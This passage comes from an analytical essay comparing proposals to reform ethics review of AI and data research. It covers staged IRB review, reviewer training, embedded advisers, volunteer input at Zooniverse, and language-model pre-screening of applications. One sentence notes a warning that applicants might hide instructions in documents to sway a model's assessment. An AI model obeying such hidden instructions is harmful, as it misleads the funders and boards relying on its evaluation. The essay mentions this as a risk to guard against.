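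A panel that can recommend withholding money also has something close to a veto, so it faces the same objection as an IRB that judges social effects. Stanford's scholars concede that worry about overreach is "not unreasonable". Their best reply is that the panel tries to improve projects and refused none in its first year. But Bernstein and colleagues found that panellists tended to act as reviewers rather than coaches, and researchers waiting for money may see no difference between the two roles. The panel consisted of academics and did not include people from the affected communities.

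### Matching review to a project's stage

A standard ethics board reviews a study's plan once, but a model may change many times before anyone uses it. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose three reviews, each covering only the next stage of work.

Before the first stage, the team states what the system is for, whose needs it serves, where it will operate and which uses are prohibited. In one example, a model estimates high-school students' risk of suicide. Counsellors may use the score to decide whom to contact, but no one may enter it in a student's record or use it for discipline.

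In stage 1, the team trains the model, usually on existing data, and doesn't share its output with anyone who could act on it. The researchers may not yet claim that the tool works in practice. Stage 2 tests the output. For example, counsellors might rate the model's scores for past or invented students, but they may not change how they treat anyone. In stage 3, people act on the output, so the board requires a way to override it, a plan to monitor errors and bias, and a plan to switch the system off. The team needs the board's approval to move from one stage to the next.

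This would help with the problem that Tanzanian committees described, in which a model changes after approval and nobody checks it again. It should also save work, because a board needn't demand evidence about clinical use from a team still exploring old records.

Eto and colleagues presented the model at more than 28 universities, medical centres and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. Washington now reviews AI systems one stage at a time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls the model "an emerging gold standard".

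Eto and colleagues cite thank-you messages from people who attended the presentations and say that reviewers feel more confident, but popularity isn't evidence that the framework protects anyone. They criticise a pilot of extra AI questions at the Department of Veterans Affairs for measuring reviewers' attitudes without showing that the questions changed decisions or improved protection, and the same criticism applies to their own work.

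The framework also fits medical tools better than collections of text. The danger from a diagnostic model grows as it gets closer to patients, so stage 1 gets the lightest review. The depression team could do its greatest harm in stage 1, by releasing the posts, and never reach stage 2. At Washington, stage 1 studies usually qualify for expedited review, and the university generally consults AI experts only for the later stages, so the team would probably release the posts without an AI expert reviewing its plans.

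Eto and colleagues want stage 1 reviewers to consider consent and the choice of data, and they warn that privacy protections alone aren't enough. A simple improvement would be to treat the release of a dataset or model as a separate stage. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* describes a South Korean scheme that divides the work into six stages. The first is a preliminary ethics review and the second is creating the dataset, which lets reviewers ask earlier what will happen to it. More stages mean more applications, though, and teams that alternate between training and testing may find the boundaries artificial.

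### Specialists and training

New stages and definitions won't help much if reviewers don't understand what they are reading. The Common Rule doesn't require a board to include anyone who knows about data. *Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law* (Kundu and Bardhan, 2025) summarises more demanding guidelines from India's medical research council, published in 2023. Under these, a committee that regularly deals with AI should include experts in the technology and in law, and all members should receive continuing training in subjects such as data analytics and machine learning.

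Training for ethics committees can be fairly short. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, describe a three-hour session they ran for committee members in France and South Africa. It starts with an hour's introduction to AI. Participants then review invented projects in groups, using a two-page checklist and a glossary of 12 terms, and spend the last hour comparing their conclusions. They have to pick out the serious problems instead of listing every possible one.

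The exercise is sensible because a long checklist can make reviewers feel that a project is safe once they have ticked every box. Aucouturier and Grinbaum tell participants about this danger. But their evidence that the session works is qualitative feedback, and they don't report testing whether members judged applications better afterwards. All three invented projects are medical: an AI coach for people with recurrent depression, a system for designing drugs, and a breast cancer tool shared among hospitals. A member could complete the session without learning how easily someone can trace a quoted post with a search engine. A board that reviews studies of online text could add an exercise in which members try to trace quotations from consenting volunteers.

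Machine-learning specialists are scarce, and one in the applicants' field may share their enthusiasm or depend on their goodwill. Small institutions could borrow experts from larger ones. US review boards can already consult outsiders, so the main expense is finding and paying them. Committees that can't always afford to meet, such as those in Tanzania, may be unable to afford this either.

Better-informed boards would make better decisions about the studies they see. They might still disagree just as much, since researchers who use online data also disagree about ethics. Boards would also still never see studies that researchers considered exempt from the entire review process.

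### Advice throughout a project

Some reformers would rely less on approval and more on advice. The Association of Internet Researchers has published ethics guidelines since 2002. The 2019 version has questions for each stage of research, from planning through collecting and analysing data to publishing and destroying the data. Researchers are supposed to return to the questions as the work changes. The guidelines do not give a single right answer for all online research, because norms differ between websites and countries.

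The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, provides similar guidance for research on computer networks. It adapts the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also recommends identifying everyone a study might affect, including people who never take part. This would include the forum's other members and the son in the clinical note, whether or not they are human subjects.

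Guidelines only help people who read them, so some universities also offer consultations with an ethicist who has no power to stop the work. McLennan and colleagues go further with "embedded ethics". Aucouturier and Grinbaum describe this model, in which an adviser works with the team from planning to implementation.

The strongest argument for continuing advice is that many problems in AI projects appear only after the work has begun. For this reason, Aucouturier and Grinbaum think advance review is often inadequate. For example, the depression team might plan to release a model that can only answer yes or no, then decide a year later to release one that writes text. If a board had ruled at the start that the study didn't involve human subjects, no board would be following it, but an adviser at the team's meetings could point out that the new model might reproduce passages from clinical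 notes.

But a team can ignore advice, as the Zurich researchers did when their committee told them to follow the platform's rules. An adviser who spends years with a team may also come to share its hopes for the project, and might hesitate to criticise colleagues who pay part of the adviser's salary. Advice therefore needs at least one fixed checkpoint, ideally before release, when a team can still withhold something. Conferences can act as a late checkpoint, but they seldom reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS rejected one in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

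Continuing advice is also expensive. Aucouturier and Grinbaum want committees to include AI ethics professionals who stay in touch with each team. They warn that the quality of all reviews could suffer at committees without the money for this.

### A say for the people who supply the data

In all of these proposals, professionals decide what is fair to the people who produced the data. Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help researchers by sorting images or transcribing old documents, has tried to involve its volunteers in that decision. Nearly a third of its projects use machine learning, often training models on the volunteers' answers. Many of these volunteers wouldn't count as human subjects on Kaushik and colleagues' account, because their answers describe galaxies or handwriting rather than themselves.

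*A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) explains how the site drew up the rules it introduced in September. Zooniverse held four workshops in 2025 with volunteers, researchers and ethics specialists, and surveyed everyone on its email list before each one. Three of the surveys drew over 1,000, 1,400 and 1,300 responses. Volunteers worried most about data quality, and their views of AI ranged from excitement to outright mistrust. The organisers concluded that volunteers needed a choice as well as information.

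Under Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework*, a project team must disclose on its home page whether it uses AI, and explain elsewhere on the site how and why. Telling volunteers that "we will use the resulting data to train a model" is too vague. Teams should label the tasks that involve AI, so that volunteers can avoid them, and provide a place to ask questions. Teams that train a model should report how well the training went. Zooniverse checks for this information when it reviews a project before launch.

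The volunteers can complain or leave, but they don't vote on projects, and their control ends when the data become public. Zooniverse requires teams to release the volunteers' classifications, normally two years after a project starts, and admits that it has "little control" over what others do with them. Some teams use restrictive licences or share data only on request. The framework is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed projects, and Burgess and Blickhan say that the surveys weren't meant as research on volunteers' opinions.

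This would be harder on a depression forum. Zooniverse's volunteers know they are contributing to research and can choose another task, whereas forum members wrote for each other, sometimes years ago, and many have left. A team could still publish a notice, offer an opt-out and show its plan to a small group of members. Those members might see risks that an outsider would miss, such as a detail that everyone on the forum would recognise.

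A small group of community members can't consent for thousands of people, and those willing to serve may not be typical. A veto would also let a community block research into its own misconduct. A team could still ask the group for advice and publish that advice with its reply, so that readers could judge whether the team had ignored a good objection.

### Screening applications with language models

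Hospitals and universities spend a lot on ethics boards. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report by an accreditation body that put annual budgets between about $295,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the number of studies and staff. A language model could read each application first and flag missing information, leaving board members more time for difficult questions.

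Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested part of this idea in Japan. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the documents for an invented cancer drug trial, which the health ministry had published for training reviewers. The model had to find the study's aims and background, its design, and the risks and benefits to participants. The researchers repeated each task ten times. GPT-4o extracted the aims and background fully correctly in 80% of runs and partly correctly in the rest, and it scored 100% on the other tasks. The older GPT-4 got the aims and background fully correct in only 30% of runs.

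This is weak evidence about how such a tool would perform on a real board's applications. All the runs used the same trial, and one person marked the answers. A model that made a mistake in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of getting ten right in a row. The researchers had also told the model which numbered sections contained the risks and benefits, but applications from different departments won't all put this information in the same place. With the detailed instructions, the model listed the same two benefits to participants every time. When the researchers simply asked for the benefits, it listed between three and eight.

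Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so they would probably do better in the pilot. But the pilot didn't test ethical judgement. Finding the paragraph on risks is much easier than noticing that a team has left out the most important risk. Hosseini and colleagues argue that people must always make the final decision, because it involves value judgements. They also cite a test in which three chatbots considered ten review scenarios. The chatbots suggested improvements and recognised vulnerable groups, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent.

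Sending an application to an outside company could also expose the people the board is meant to protect, because the application may name a clinic or a tribal community that the published paper will leave out. A university can run a model on its own computers instead, but the cost of staff and equipment could use up the savings.

The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research advise against using it substantially to evaluate research proposals, partly for these reasons. TechInHSR's *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports that the third version, from May 2026, also warns funders that applicants might hide instructions in a document to win a better assessment. The guidelines aren't binding, and they address researchers, research organisations and funders, not ethics committees. A European committee could therefore use a model for screening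 without breaking them, but it would run the same risks.

The safest use of a model in ethics review is to check whether an application states what the team will release, in what form and to whom, and to return the application if that information is missing. If the model made a mistake, the researchers would only have to send an email. If it instead sorted applications into risky and safe, a mistake could mean that nobody read a dangerous plan carefully.

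### The case for less review

Most of these proposals would add work to a system that many researchers already find too slow. American researchers spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on regulatory and administrative matters, according to *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), in which FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, summarises a National Academies report. That report contains 53 options for reducing bureaucracy, including some for research on people (Seger, *NASEM Releases Report on Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*, 2025). Its committee wanted regulators to match new requirements to the risks involved, according to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025). Earlier reports had made similar appeals for decades, but few of their recommendations took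 effect, according to *Simplify Research Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The Trump administration's planned revision of the Common Rule follows the same reasoning. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) quotes officials who argue that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". Gill opposes the plan and suggests that the spread of AI and newer technology for health records could instead be reasons to strengthen protection.

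The argument for less review is a serious one for data research. Most studies of existing text probably hurt nobody, but review delays every team that goes through it. Boards often disagree with one another, so some of the changes they demand must be unnecessary. The medical panels that Lidz and colleagues observed considered consent forms more reliably than the balance of risks and benefits. If boards treated data studies the same way, review would burden researchers without making anyone safer. A board that can stop a study may also stop one that embarrasses a powerful company.

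The 40% figure, however, covers grant applications, accounting, animal research and everything else that funders and regulators require, so it doesn't show how much time ethics boards take. Most studies of public posts and de-identified records already avoid full review, so they can account for little of the 40%. There isn't much review of these studies left to remove, since the 2017 revision also widened the exemptions to reduce "unnecessary burden", in the words of Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist whom Kusterbeck interviewed.

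Universities could spare researchers the wait to find out that they don't need review by letting them answer a short set of questions online, as some already do. Researchers could start the same day if their answers showed that the study was clearly harmless. That would free a board's time for the few teams that plan to release private or traceable text. Supporters of lighter regulation and of staged review both want scrutiny to depend on risk. They differ mainly over whether a file of public posts can be risky at all, and the results on re-identification make it hard to argue that it can't.

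The table compares the seven proposals by the gaps they would close.

| Proposal | Studies that no board sees | Harm to groups | Changes after the first review | Reviewers' lack of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definitions or a harm test | Partly; US companies would mostly stay outside | Only with a broad harm test | No | No |
| Separate review for effects on society | Yes, if the team needs a grant | Yes | Partly, through annual reports | Partly, through a mixed panel |
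| Review by stage | No | Partly, through checks for bias | Yes | Partly, through questions for each stage |
| Specialists and training | No | Partly, if training covers it | No | Yes |
| Advice throughout a project | Yes, if the team seeks it | Yes, but only as advice | Yes | Partly |
| A say for contributors | Yes, on platforms that require it | Partly | Partly, through progress reports | Partly, through knowledge of the community |
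| Screening by language models | No | No | No | Slightly, by finding missing information |
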